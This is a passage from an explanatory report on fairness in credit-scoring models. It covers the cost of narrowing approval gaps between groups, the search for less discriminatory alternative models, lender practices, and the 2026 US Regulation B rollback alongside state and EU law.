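Valdrighi and colleagues tested these results on the Federal Reserve's credit score data for Black and white borrowers, again with a gain of 1 and a loss of 5. They simulated 500,000 applicants and tried 200 weights on fairness, from 0 for pure profit to 1 for pure fairness. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal by 50, while the number of points gained by repaying varied.

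The most profitable cutoffs at the start were about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. They differed because the lender could use race. With the Rawlsian measure, a fairer rule dominated every rule with a weight below the level in the second column:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight | Repayment probability above which a loan raises scores |
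|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 80% |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 67% |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 50% |

The cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. The more a repaid loan helped borrowers, the further the lender could lower the cutoff for Black applicants and still do better the second time.

Under the egalitarian measure, however, a fairness weight of around 0.4 raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to 700 when repaying brought a 75-point gain. White applicants made up 88% of the total, so the lender lost more by turning them away than it gained from Black applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

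Even the Rawlsian result may be too optimistic for a real lender. The comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out the lender's losses on the extra loans in the first. These losses are tiny when the cutoff is just below the break-even probability but grow as the cutoff falls further, and a cut from 655 to 550 is large. The lender also gets the later profit only if the borrowers come back, and some may use their better scores to borrow elsewhere.

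The model also assumes that repaying a loan makes someone more likely to repay the next one. However, a higher score after repayment may only reflect that the borrower was already reliable. The lender would still benefit from this information, but the loan would not have improved the borrower's finances.

### Gains from borrowers' decline

A lender's results can also improve because its borrowers are worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues showed this with an extreme case in which repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. When they measured performance by accuracy, some fairer rules came out ahead on their second use, even though the average chance of repayment among Black applicants had fallen.

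This happens because people who are very likely to default are easy to classify. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, either decision will be wrong half the time. Suppose the lender approves the loan, the borrower defaults, and their chance of repaying next time falls to 20%. Refusing them next time will be wrong only 20% of the time, so accuracy improves even though the borrower is worse off. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead counted gains and losses only on approved loans, no fairer rule improved the lender's results in this case.

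The profit formula in the 2022 study has the same weakness as accuracy, because it counts a loss when the lender refuses people who would have repaid. If those people become less likely to repay, that loss shrinks and reported profit rises, even though the lender has earned nothing more.

Equal opportunity can mislead in a similar way because it counts only applicants who would repay. If being refused damages people's finances so much that they could no longer repay a loan, they drop out of the calculation, and their group's measured treatment can improve as a result.

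## Less discriminatory models in practice and in law

Narrowing a gap between groups doesn't always cost a lender money. US lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a model that would serve the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice leads to worse outcomes for a protected group. The lender then responds with a business justification, such as the need to predict default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

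On a plot of profit against the gap, such a model dominates the lender's own or very nearly does. The doctrine therefore pushes lenders towards the frontier but mostly leaves them free to choose a point on it.

### When a smaller gap is free

The simplest case is a lender whose model lies inside the frontier. In the earlier list of six scorecards, a lender using C could switch to B, which has a smaller gap and earns more. A lender can end up in this position by setting a cutoff badly, using an outdated model or training a model for accuracy instead of profit.

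Even when no better model is available, a lender may have many equally good ones to choose from. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain that two models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. The earlier lender approved 64 repayers and 6 defaulters. An alternative model might approve the same numbers but divide them differently between the groups:

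| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Older repayers approved | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Younger repayers approved | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Older defaulters approved | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Younger defaulters approved | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Profit in euros | 15.40 | 15.40 |
| Gap in approval rates | 25 points | 8 points |

The alternative makes 22 mistakes, just like the current model, but fewer of them are refusals of creditworthy younger people.

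A lender can produce such alternatives by rerunning the same training program. Training usually involves some randomness, such as which past loans the program uses and the order it processes them in, so each run produces a slightly different model.

A lender that predicts repayment very well has less room to reduce discrimination without losing profit. If it knows every applicant's exact probability of repaying and uses the most profitable cutoff, any change to whom it approves lowers its expected profit, except among applicants exactly at the cutoff. Small changes may still cost little.

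### What a search can guarantee

Laufer and colleagues worked out which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are arithmetically possible, given each group's size and repayment rate. Suppose the example lender had 1,000 applicants in the same proportions. A perfectly accurate rule would approve only those who would repay, 500 of the 600 older applicants and 300 of the 400 younger ones, leaving a gap of 8 percentage points. If the rule also approved 33 younger applicants who would default, the gap would close and the rule would still be about 97% accurate. The example lender is only 78% accurate, so it is arithmetically possible for a rule to match its accuracy with no gap.

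Laufer and colleagues found that a rule with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings. But a lender may not be able to learn that rule from the information it has about applicants.

They also proved that searching for a model with a smaller gap and no loss of performance is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They argue that this is unlikely to stop lenders in practice, because lenders can find a better model without finding the best one. When they randomly generated alternatives of the same type as an existing model, some had smaller gaps on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance.

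For some simple models, a lender can search directly for the best alternative. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun proposed a method for linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of their features exceeds a cutoff. The method looks for the weights that give the smallest gap while limiting both the false positive and false negative rates.

If neither of a new model's error rates is higher than the current model's, and all loans are the same size, the lender earns at least as much with the new model. A profit-seeking lender doesn't need a condition this strict, since it could accept a few more defaults in exchange for enough additional repaid loans.

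The method uses a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities, such as the decision on each applicant, must be whole numbers. Software for these problems can calculate the most that any solution could improve on the best one found so far. If that amount is zero, the lender has proof that no other linear model meeting the conditions has a smaller gap on those records.

That proof doesn't extend to future applicants. Laufer and colleagues show how badly a test based on old records can mislead. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everyone in the lender's past records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. If no two applicants are identical, this rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no approval gap among the new applicants. But it is useless, because it only memorizes which past applicants repaid and can't predict which new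 ones will. A flexible model can do much the same thing in a way that is harder to notice.

Lenders normally guard against memorization by testing a model on a hold-out sample, but a court comparing two models may have no data that is new to both sides. More recent applications show whom a model approved, but repayment outcomes can take years to observe and are missing for refused applicants.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical test can define a less discriminatory alternative. A court has to judge whether the alternative is likely to work on future applicants, and has more reason to doubt this if the alternative is much more complicated than the lender's model.

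### When to stop searching

A lender could keep retraining forever, since the next model might always be less discriminatory. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) compare the cost of training one more model with the improvement it will probably bring.

Suppose retraining gives models with gaps spread evenly between 10 and 20 points, and all of them predict well enough to use. After n models, the smallest gap averages 10 + 10 / (n + 1) points. One more model reduces it by an average of 10 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) points, so the benefit of each additional model falls quickly.

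| Models trained | Average smallest gap in points | Average reduction from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 10.2 | 0.003 |

If each model costs $50 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, training another model is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 0.005 points. A lender that had to choose the number of models in advance would train 44.

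A real lender doesn't know how the gaps are distributed and can only estimate each model's gap from a limited sample. Hays and colleagues developed a procedure that accounts for both problems. After each new model, it gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the expected improvement from the next one. Once the limit falls below the lender's threshold, the lender can stop searching and show the calculation to a court or regulator.

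They tested the procedure on public credit and housing data with several types of model. In every case, after about 60 models, each additional one improved results by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the improvements were already tiny after fewer than ten.

The guarantee covers only the training procedure that the lender repeats. A lender that retrains the same scorecard a million times may still miss a much fairer one that uses different features. Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use their method to spot this kind of misplaced effort.

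### What the fintech audit found

More accurate predictions don't necessarily narrow the gap in approval rates. Coots and colleagues audited race- and gender-blind scoring, found errors, and showed that correcting them would make it harder for Black applicants to get a loan.

They mainly studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on loans to every group. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group for its risk. They measured return as the annualized internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent.

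| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively cheap loans for their level of risk. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this can't explain the pattern, because its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. To check whether these borrowers were better at shopping around, Coots and colleagues estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the differences remained.

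The platform's interest rates suggest that its score made the same errors as the researchers' blind model. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. If the score had been accurate for every group, default rates should have been about equal across groups charged the same rate.

Adding race and gender to the researchers' model to correct the errors would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The model's AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so two models that rank applicants almost equally well can produce quite different outcomes for a group.

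Coots and colleagues say the cause of the errors is hard to identify. The errors may arise because groups differ in ways that the permitted features don't capture, such as whether relatives can help when money is short. New features might remove the errors without using race or gender, but nobody knows which ones would work or whether lenders could collect them.

The audit will have put some borrowers in the wrong group, because the platform inferred race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. Comparing returns on loans also can't show whether the lender unfairly refused applicants.

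### How lenders search in practice

Most lenders use much simpler methods than these researchers do. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions look for discrimination. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rules in 2026.

Every regulated lender in the study had a fair lending team. The teams usually start by reviewing a model's features for protected characteristics and close proxies. Some teams sort features into green, yellow and red lists, where red features are forbidden and yellow ones need more analysis. The teams also compare outcomes between groups for the models that affect consumers most.

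Many lenders search for an alternative model if a gap is large enough to worry them. Their main method is drop-one analysis, which removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. This can work for a scorecard with ten features, but a complex model with hundreds of overlapping features can often recover the missing information from the others. Several interviewees considered the method out of date. A few lenders develop thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

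Many lenders also keep information about race away from their model developers because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. A separate team tests for racial gaps and may not be allowed to share the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because repeated use could indirectly reveal applicants' race.

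Lenders mostly test for gaps by race and sex, even though the law covers other characteristics. Many US lenders may therefore never measure the age gap that Kozodoi and colleagues studied.

### How much performance lenders give up

Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied would accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee described model builders who rejected an alternative because a measure of its predictive power was 0.49 instead of 0.50. Another said colleagues would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful.

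Relying on differences that small is hard to justify statistically. Even with nearly 80,000 loans, Coots and colleagues could estimate their blind model's AUC only to within about 0.004. Testing two models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.000001 is still far too small to matter. One interviewee also pointed out that if a lender lets a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining, it's hard to see why a similar loss should rule out a fairer model.

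The size of the tolerance matters because the first reductions in a gap often take little profit. In the two-group example, a lender with separate cutoffs could close 36% of the gap by giving up 2% of its profit, though a shared cutoff would close far less of the gap for the same loss. A lender that refuses any loss can narrow the gap only if its current model lies inside the frontier or has an equally profitable alternative.

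The business side usually makes the final decision, and it can reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. Some lenders treat the search mainly as a way to produce documents for regulators. Interviewees said that regular examinations by regulators motivated them much more than the threat of private lawsuits.

The online lender Upstart also disagreed with the outside monitor of its fair lending practices, the law firm Relman Colfax, about how to decide whether an alternative model performed well enough to be viable. Upstart had agreed to the monitoring, which ended in 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

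The interviews aren't a representative survey. Black and colleagues didn't speak to anyone from smaller institutions, and people may have described their employers' practices too favorably. Still, people in several roles reported strict limits on performance.

### What US law allows a lender to use

US law restricts how a lender may narrow a gap between groups. Using a lower cutoff for one race or sex is disparate treatment, even if the lender wants to help a disadvantaged group, because it bases the decision directly on a protected characteristic. The frontier with group-specific cutoffs is therefore mainly a benchmark for these characteristics, and lenders have to look for alternatives among models that treat applicants the same way regardless of group.

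The law is less clear about using group data while developing such a model. Some lenders in the interview study were comfortable using the data to compare finished models but considered using it in training too risky. Black and colleagues think lenders are often too cautious about this.

Age is different, because scoring systems may use it within the limits described earlier. The official commentary on Regulation B also allows lenders to use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. A lender could therefore build a separate model for applicants under 25. It's less clear that the lender could lower the cutoff for them just to equalize approval rates, because it would then be using age for something other than predicting repayment.

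Lenders often measure gaps with the ratio of two groups' approval rates. Credit law sets no threshold for this ratio, although many people assume that four-fifths or more is safe. That benchmark comes from hiring guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The example lender, with its ratio of 0.69, would fail this test, but passing it wouldn't protect a lender from a claim.

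The ratio can also hide large differences in refusals. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

### How much cost the law expects

Courts and regulators have never settled how much a lender must spend or lose to adopt a fairer model. Hays and colleagues read the case law as not requiring firms to bear significant costs, but also not letting them dismiss an alternative just because it costs something. In 2020, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail simply because it involved some additional cost.

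According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending, and have rejected arguments based on market forces. If one group shops around less, a lender could raise its profit by charging that group's members more for the same risk, but it probably couldn't use that profit to defend the gap in interest rates. A frontier meant for a court should therefore leave out this kind of gain. Courts have not yet applied these principles to algorithmic pricing.

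### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended lenders' decisions to be subject to an "effects test" borrowed from employment law. The new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not recognize disparate impact liability, according to the CFPB's official page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

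Under the new text, a neutral criterion can violate the act only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. A lender whose model has unnecessarily large but unintended gaps no longer violates the act, as the CFPB reads it. The word "advantaging" could also discourage voluntary efforts to reduce gaps, since a lender that chose a feature because it raised one group's approval rate might have to explain why the feature wasn't an intentional proxy.

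The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to groups that have trouble getting it. These programs were a rare legal way to take race or sex into account openly. The CFPB now bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. In a lawsuit against the rule, NFHA (2026) argues that this effectively ends for-profit lenders' right to offer such programs.

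The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a nonprofit, filed its suit on May 27 in Washington with another nonprofit and two companies that help lenders comply with fair lending law. One of the companies, SolasAI, makes software that helps lenders reduce discrimination in their models. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread the act, failed to analyze the rule's costs properly and had no lawfully appointed director.

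The two companies say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back. They have a financial interest in the case, but their claim fits the interview study's finding that lenders do this work mainly because regulators expect it.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It challenges the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, special purpose programs and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

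Borrowers can still sue under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB rule's interpretation of the act. Lower courts have allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. However, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, so borrowers could find it hard to win damages for decisions made before then.

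### The case for and against the change

Supporters of the rule rely mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB concluded that this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate impact claims in housing relied heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which ECOA doesn't contain.

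NFHA responds that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. This textual argument is weak because the quoted words come from the Court's opinion, not the statute. The historical argument is stronger. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the following year. NFHA also notes that Congress failed to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, although bills fail for many reasons.

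Another argument for the rule is practical. Industry commenters expected it to reduce unnecessary burdens (Orrick, 2026). *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) praises it as a disciplined return to the statutory text that also reflects the realities of compliance. Lenders had complained that nobody could tell them how long to search for alternatives or how much performance to give up.

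These complaints are partly justified, since the interviews showed that even lenders who wanted to comply lacked clear standards. But the CFPB could have reduced that uncertainty by defining the duty better, for example by setting a maximum loss of performance or accepting a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues developed. The argument about burden is weakest when a lender's model lies inside the frontier, because the lender could narrow the gap for little more than the cost of the search.

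Supporters also worry that liability for unequal outcomes pushes lenders to consider race. The worry has a real basis, since someone has to know or estimate applicants' race to measure a gap in outcomes. But a lender can measure the gap without using race in its decisions, as many lenders in the interview study do.

Opponents' main practical concern is that models can reproduce past disadvantages even when nobody intends them to. Without disparate impact liability, a lender has less reason to check for this, even when a fix would cost it nothing. NFHA says the CFPB acknowledged that the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, though the number of comments is weak evidence of who is right.

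### Housing loans and state law

Disparate impact claims remain possible for home loans. The Fair Housing Act covers housing-related credit, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the act allows such claims. But the act doesn't cover credit cards or ordinary personal loans, and it doesn't prohibit age discrimination. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate impact cases while a 2025 executive order directs them to stop relying on the doctrine, so enforcement now depends largely on private plaintiffs and the states.

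Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending.

States can also use consumer protection laws against unfair practices. Gillis and colleagues explain that, under the federal standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. Unlike the test in a disparate impact case, this one weighs harm against benefit. It could therefore apply to a model that is already on the frontier, if giving up a little profit would prevent a large harm. How courts would apply it to lending models is still uncertain. Every state has a consumer protection law of this general kind, but seven exempt most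 lenders.

New Jersey has gone furthest in spelling out disparate impact. In December 2025, it adopted detailed rules that cover home lending along with employment, housing and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block them on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes its complaints:

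- A plaintiff can rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants.
- The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

The association argues that the safest way to avoid liability under these rules is to make decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. It also claims that the rules violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides them. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

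The third complaint matters most for the search for alternatives. If a lender literally had to prove that no better model exists, it could almost never do so, because there are so many models it could try. It could show instead that it had searched reasonably and that more searching was unlikely to help. How heavy the burden is in practice may depend on whether New Jersey would accept this.

The association's first complaint also matters for measuring gaps. Census figures may show that a group earns less on average, but they don't show who applied to a particular lender or whom it approved, so that lender's gap could be much larger or smaller than the figures suggest.

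### Credit scoring in EU law

EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A lender would struggle to show that its scorecard was necessary if an equally good one had a smaller gap between groups, so this test can also lead lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

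EU directives apply this principle to discrimination by race, ethnic origin and sex in goods and services, including loans. A revised consumer credit directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, extends protection against discrimination to other grounds, including age. It still allows lenders to offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Before using a system, lenders must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027. The act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify a fairness criterion.

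## The price of partial and of near-perfect fairness

The law rarely specifies a point on the frontier, so a lender has to decide how much profit to give up for a smaller gap between groups. The best-known estimates come from Kozodoi and colleagues. Reducing SP, their measure of separation, to below 0.2 cost an average of 4.91% of profit, and reducing it to zero cost more than 35%. Both figures depend heavily on the baseline, and the second reflects the methods tested more than any unavoidable cost of fairness.

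### What 5% buys

An SP of 0.2 can mean that a lender approves 60% of young applicants who would repay and 80% of older ones, and approves 20% of young applicants who would default and 40% of older ones. This lender refuses creditworthy young people twice as often as creditworthy older people. If it approved both groups at the older group's rate, 200 more of every 1,000 young applicants who would repay would get a loan.

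Kozodoi and colleagues describe this as reducing discrimination to a "reasonable" extent, and point out that regulation doesn't require perfect fairness. But a legal gap can still be large. The ratio of 60 to 80 is 0.75, which would miss even the four-fifths benchmark from hiring. The same SP could also come from equal approval rates among repayers and a 40-point gap among defaulters, which many people would mind much less. A lender should look at the two gaps separately before deciding whether the reduction is worth its price.

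The limit of 0.2 is also loose. Across the seven data sets, the ordinary scorecards had an average SP of 0.22, and on three of them the average was already below 0.2. Partial fairness seems to cost lenders little partly because many scorecards had almost reached the limit before anyone tried to make them fairer.

### The price in euros

Kozodoi and colleagues put the loss from getting SP below 0.2 at no more than 0.01 euros of profit per euro applied for, including refused applications. Their models approved about 58% of applicants, so a lender would need about 1.7 billion euros of applications to lend 1 billion, and the loss could reach 17 million euros over the life of the loans.

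That is the maximum, and the average is much lower. The ordinary scorecards earned about 0.041 per euro requested, and 4.91% of that is 0.002. The table applies the same average profit to both headline figures:

| | Loss per euro requested | Loss on 1 billion euros lent |
|---|---|---|
| SP below 0.2, highest loss | 0.010 | 17 million |
| SP below 0.2, average loss | 0.002 | 3.5 million |
| SP of zero, at 35% of profit | 0.014 | 25 million |

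These are rough conversions, and some of the money may never have existed, because the study's formula charges twice for refusing a good borrower.

### Which baseline and which profit

The percentages are measured against the most profitable model, which may be very different from the one a lender uses now. On the UK data, reject option classification, which favors the disadvantaged group near the cutoff, earned an average of 0.0181 per euro with an SP of 0.02. Ordinary scorecards earned 0.0180, so a lender already using one could have removed nearly the whole gap without losing profit. But the most profitable model, group-wise Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores of each age group separately, earned 0.0244. Reject option classification earned 26% less than that.

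Platt scaling also produced an SP of 0.53, by far the largest gap on the UK data. A lender that would never use such a model, or couldn't legally use it, shouldn't count the profit it gives up as a cost of fairness. The most profitable model it could use is a better baseline for deciding what to do next. The model already in use is a better baseline for forecasting how next year's profit will change, but it can make fairness look free when the lender has merely replaced a bad scorecard.

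The unit of profit can even reverse the ranking of two fairer rules. The earlier lender with 100 applicants could become stricter or more lenient:

| Rule | Approved | Total profit | Change in total | Profit per euro lent | Change per euro lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 15.40 | – | 0.220 | – |
| Stricter | 66 | 14.33 | −7% | 0.217 | −1% |
| More lenient | 76 | 14.83 | −4% | 0.195 | −11% |

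A manager with a target for profit per euro lent would choose the stricter rule, even though it earns less money. Profit per applicant gives the same ranking as total profit if the number of applicants stays the same. But if a fairer rule attracts more applicants, total profit could rise while profit per applicant falls. Total profit is usually the better measure for a lender with spare money to lend.

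### Average and marginal cost

The average cost of a reduction is its total cost divided by the number of points closed. The marginal cost is the cost of the next point, and a lender should use it to decide when to stop.

In the earlier list of scorecards, closing the last 10 points of the gap, from D to E, costs 0.13 per point, so a lender willing to pay 0.08 per point should stop at D. A lender who looked only at the average cost might choose E instead, because moving from A to E closes the whole 30-point gap at a cost of 1.8, or 0.06 per point.

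Suppose a lender's most profitable scorecard has an SP of 0.30. On the headline figures, reducing SP to 0.20 costs 4.91% of profit, or about 0.5% for each 0.01. Reducing it from 0.20 to zero costs at least another 30%, or 1.5% for each 0.01. For a lender already at 0.20, the second figure is the relevant one, though a more detailed curve would be better, since the first reductions below 0.20 probably cost less than the last ones.

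A lender can estimate marginal cost by comparing its model with neighboring models on the frontier. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) recommends looking for a neighbor that improves one fairness measure without worsening the others. Otherwise a lender might pay to narrow the gap in error rates without noticing that the gap in approval rates has grown. Sometimes no such neighbor exists, and the lender can improve one measure only by worsening another.

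### Is a 35% loss unavoidable?

The appendix to Kozodoi and colleagues' study gives reasons to doubt it. The table shows the average results of reject option classification on each data set. The last column compares it with whichever method, including ordinary scorecards, earned the most on average.

| Data set | Default rate | SP of ordinary scorecards | SP after processing | Profit against ordinary scorecards | Profit against the best method |
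|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 4% | 0.21 | 0.02 | +1% | −26% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 0.14 | 0.05 | −4% | −11% |
| Home Credit | 8% | 0.24 | 0.02 | −5% | −6% |
| Taiwan | 23% | 0.09 | 0.03 | −20% | −42% |
| PAKDD | 26% | 0.41 | 0.06 | −42% | −44% |
| German | 30% | 0.20 | 0.09 | −48% | −49% |
| Benelux | 33% | 0.27 | 0.07 | −24% | −29% |

On Home Credit, the largest data set, near-perfect fairness cost about as much as the 5% headline figure for partial fairness. Compared with ordinary scorecards, near-perfect fairness cost 5% or less on all three data sets with low default rates and at least 20% on the other four. One likely reason is that when more than nine in ten applicants repay, approving one person instead of another seldom leads to a default, but seven data sets are too few to be sure.

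A simple calculation also limits how much fairness can cost when the disadvantaged group is small. As noted earlier, a lender can bring SP to zero by moving only that group's cutoff. SP is zero when the approval rates of repayers and defaulters add up to the same total in both groups. As the lender lowers the young group's cutoff, its total rises from 0, where everyone is refused, to 2, where everyone is approved, so it must match the older group's total somewhere on the way. (If many applicants have the same score, the lender may need a lottery at the cutoff.)

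Changing the decision on one applicant costs at most the return on a repaid loan, 0.2664 per euro, or the average loss on a default, 0.275. If young people are a share s of applicants and all want loans of the same size, then

cost of fairness ≤ s × 0.275

On Home Credit, s is 0.04, so the cost is at most 0.011 per euro. That is 5% of the 0.223 that a lender would earn by approving everyone. If the lender also counts the study's extra charge for refusing good applicants, the maximum cost doubles to about 10%. But 0.011 is 30% of the 0.0367 earned with the study's ordinary scorecards.

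The earlier calculation, which counted only the losses from extra defaults, gives a tighter limit on the cost if the lender currently refuses young people too often. If 8% of young applicants default, approving all of them adds at most 0.04 × 0.08 × 0.275 = 0.0009 in losses, or 2.4% of the reported profit. Even if they default twice as often, the limit is about 5%. A cost of 35% on this data set would therefore result from a flaw in the method.

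The limit is much less useful for the German data, where 19% of borrowers are young and 30% default. The first formula gives 0.052 per euro, which is more than the ordinary scorecards earned. The tighter version gives 0.016, or 32% of profit if young people default at the average rate. The true cost could be far lower, but this calculation can't show whether it is.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar limit for decision-makers who can approve only a fixed number of people. Each extra approval in one group requires a refusal in the other. For a lender, the worst swap replaces a repayer with a defaulter and costs 0.2664 + 0.275 = 0.54, about twice as much as a single changed decision. The cost is also small when the decision-maker approves nearly everyone or nearly no one, because few swaps are possible.

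They tested the effect of group size on US census data by randomly removing members of the disadvantaged group. As the group shrank, imposing fairness led to smaller losses. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves a related result for a different criterion, proportional fairness. A rule that meets this criterion makes at least as many correct approvals as an unconstrained rule would, multiplied by the larger group's share of the population. If young people are 4% of applicants, the fair rule makes at least 96% as many correct approvals. The guarantee doesn't extend to every measure of gain, so a lender can't assume that it holds for profit.

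These limits all assume that the lender can treat the groups differently, which US law generally forbids for race and sex. If a lender has to infer group membership from other features, errors in that inference can cause a loss of accuracy proportional to 1 divided by the permitted gap, according to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024). Cutting the permitted gap from 10 points to 1 could make this part of the loss ten times as large. Near-perfect fairness may therefore be expensive for a lender without separate cutoffs, even when the disadvantaged group is small.

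### Costs and benefits outside the frontier

A frontier based on loan profits leaves out legal risk. Suppose a fairer model costs a lender 2 million euros but cuts the chance of a 50 million euro settlement from 6% to 2%. The lender saves an average of 2 million euros in settlement costs, so the model's net cost is zero. The 2026 change to Regulation B reduces such savings for US lenders, which makes fairness more expensive for them without changing the profit on any loan. The effect on a lender's reputation is harder to express in money. One lawyer interviewed by Black et al. appealed to reputation by asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

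Compliance costs can change which method is cheapest. Kozodoi and colleagues note that building fairness into training means replacing the scorecard, which may require regulatory approval, while adjusting the existing scorecard's outputs leaves most of the system in place. A small lender might rationally give up a little more loan profit to avoid rebuilding its model.

Most of the estimates also hold interest rates fixed. At the study's prices, an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying is unprofitable, but the loan would break even if the return rose from 0.27 to 0.275 × 0.55 / 0.45 = 0.34. Charging higher interest could therefore reduce the lender's cost of approving more people, though it would replace some of the gap in approvals with a gap in prices. Higher payments could also cause more defaults.

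Competition affects how much applicants gain from what a lender spends on fairness. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, showed that two fair lenders can create an unfair market. Suppose each lender refuses 20% of the repayers in both groups. For group A, the lenders use independent models, so both refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of repayers. For group B, they buy the same model from an outside company, so they refuse the same 20% of people. Each lender satisfies equal opportunity, but 96% of the repayers in A can get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 80% in B.

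In experiments on Lending Club loans, Gradwohl and colleagues found that making each lender fair often widened the gap across the market. In a simulation in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), however, a second lender narrowed the gap when the first had a very high cutoff. These findings are compatible because a second lender gives refused applicants another chance, but that chance is worth little if both lenders make the same mistakes.

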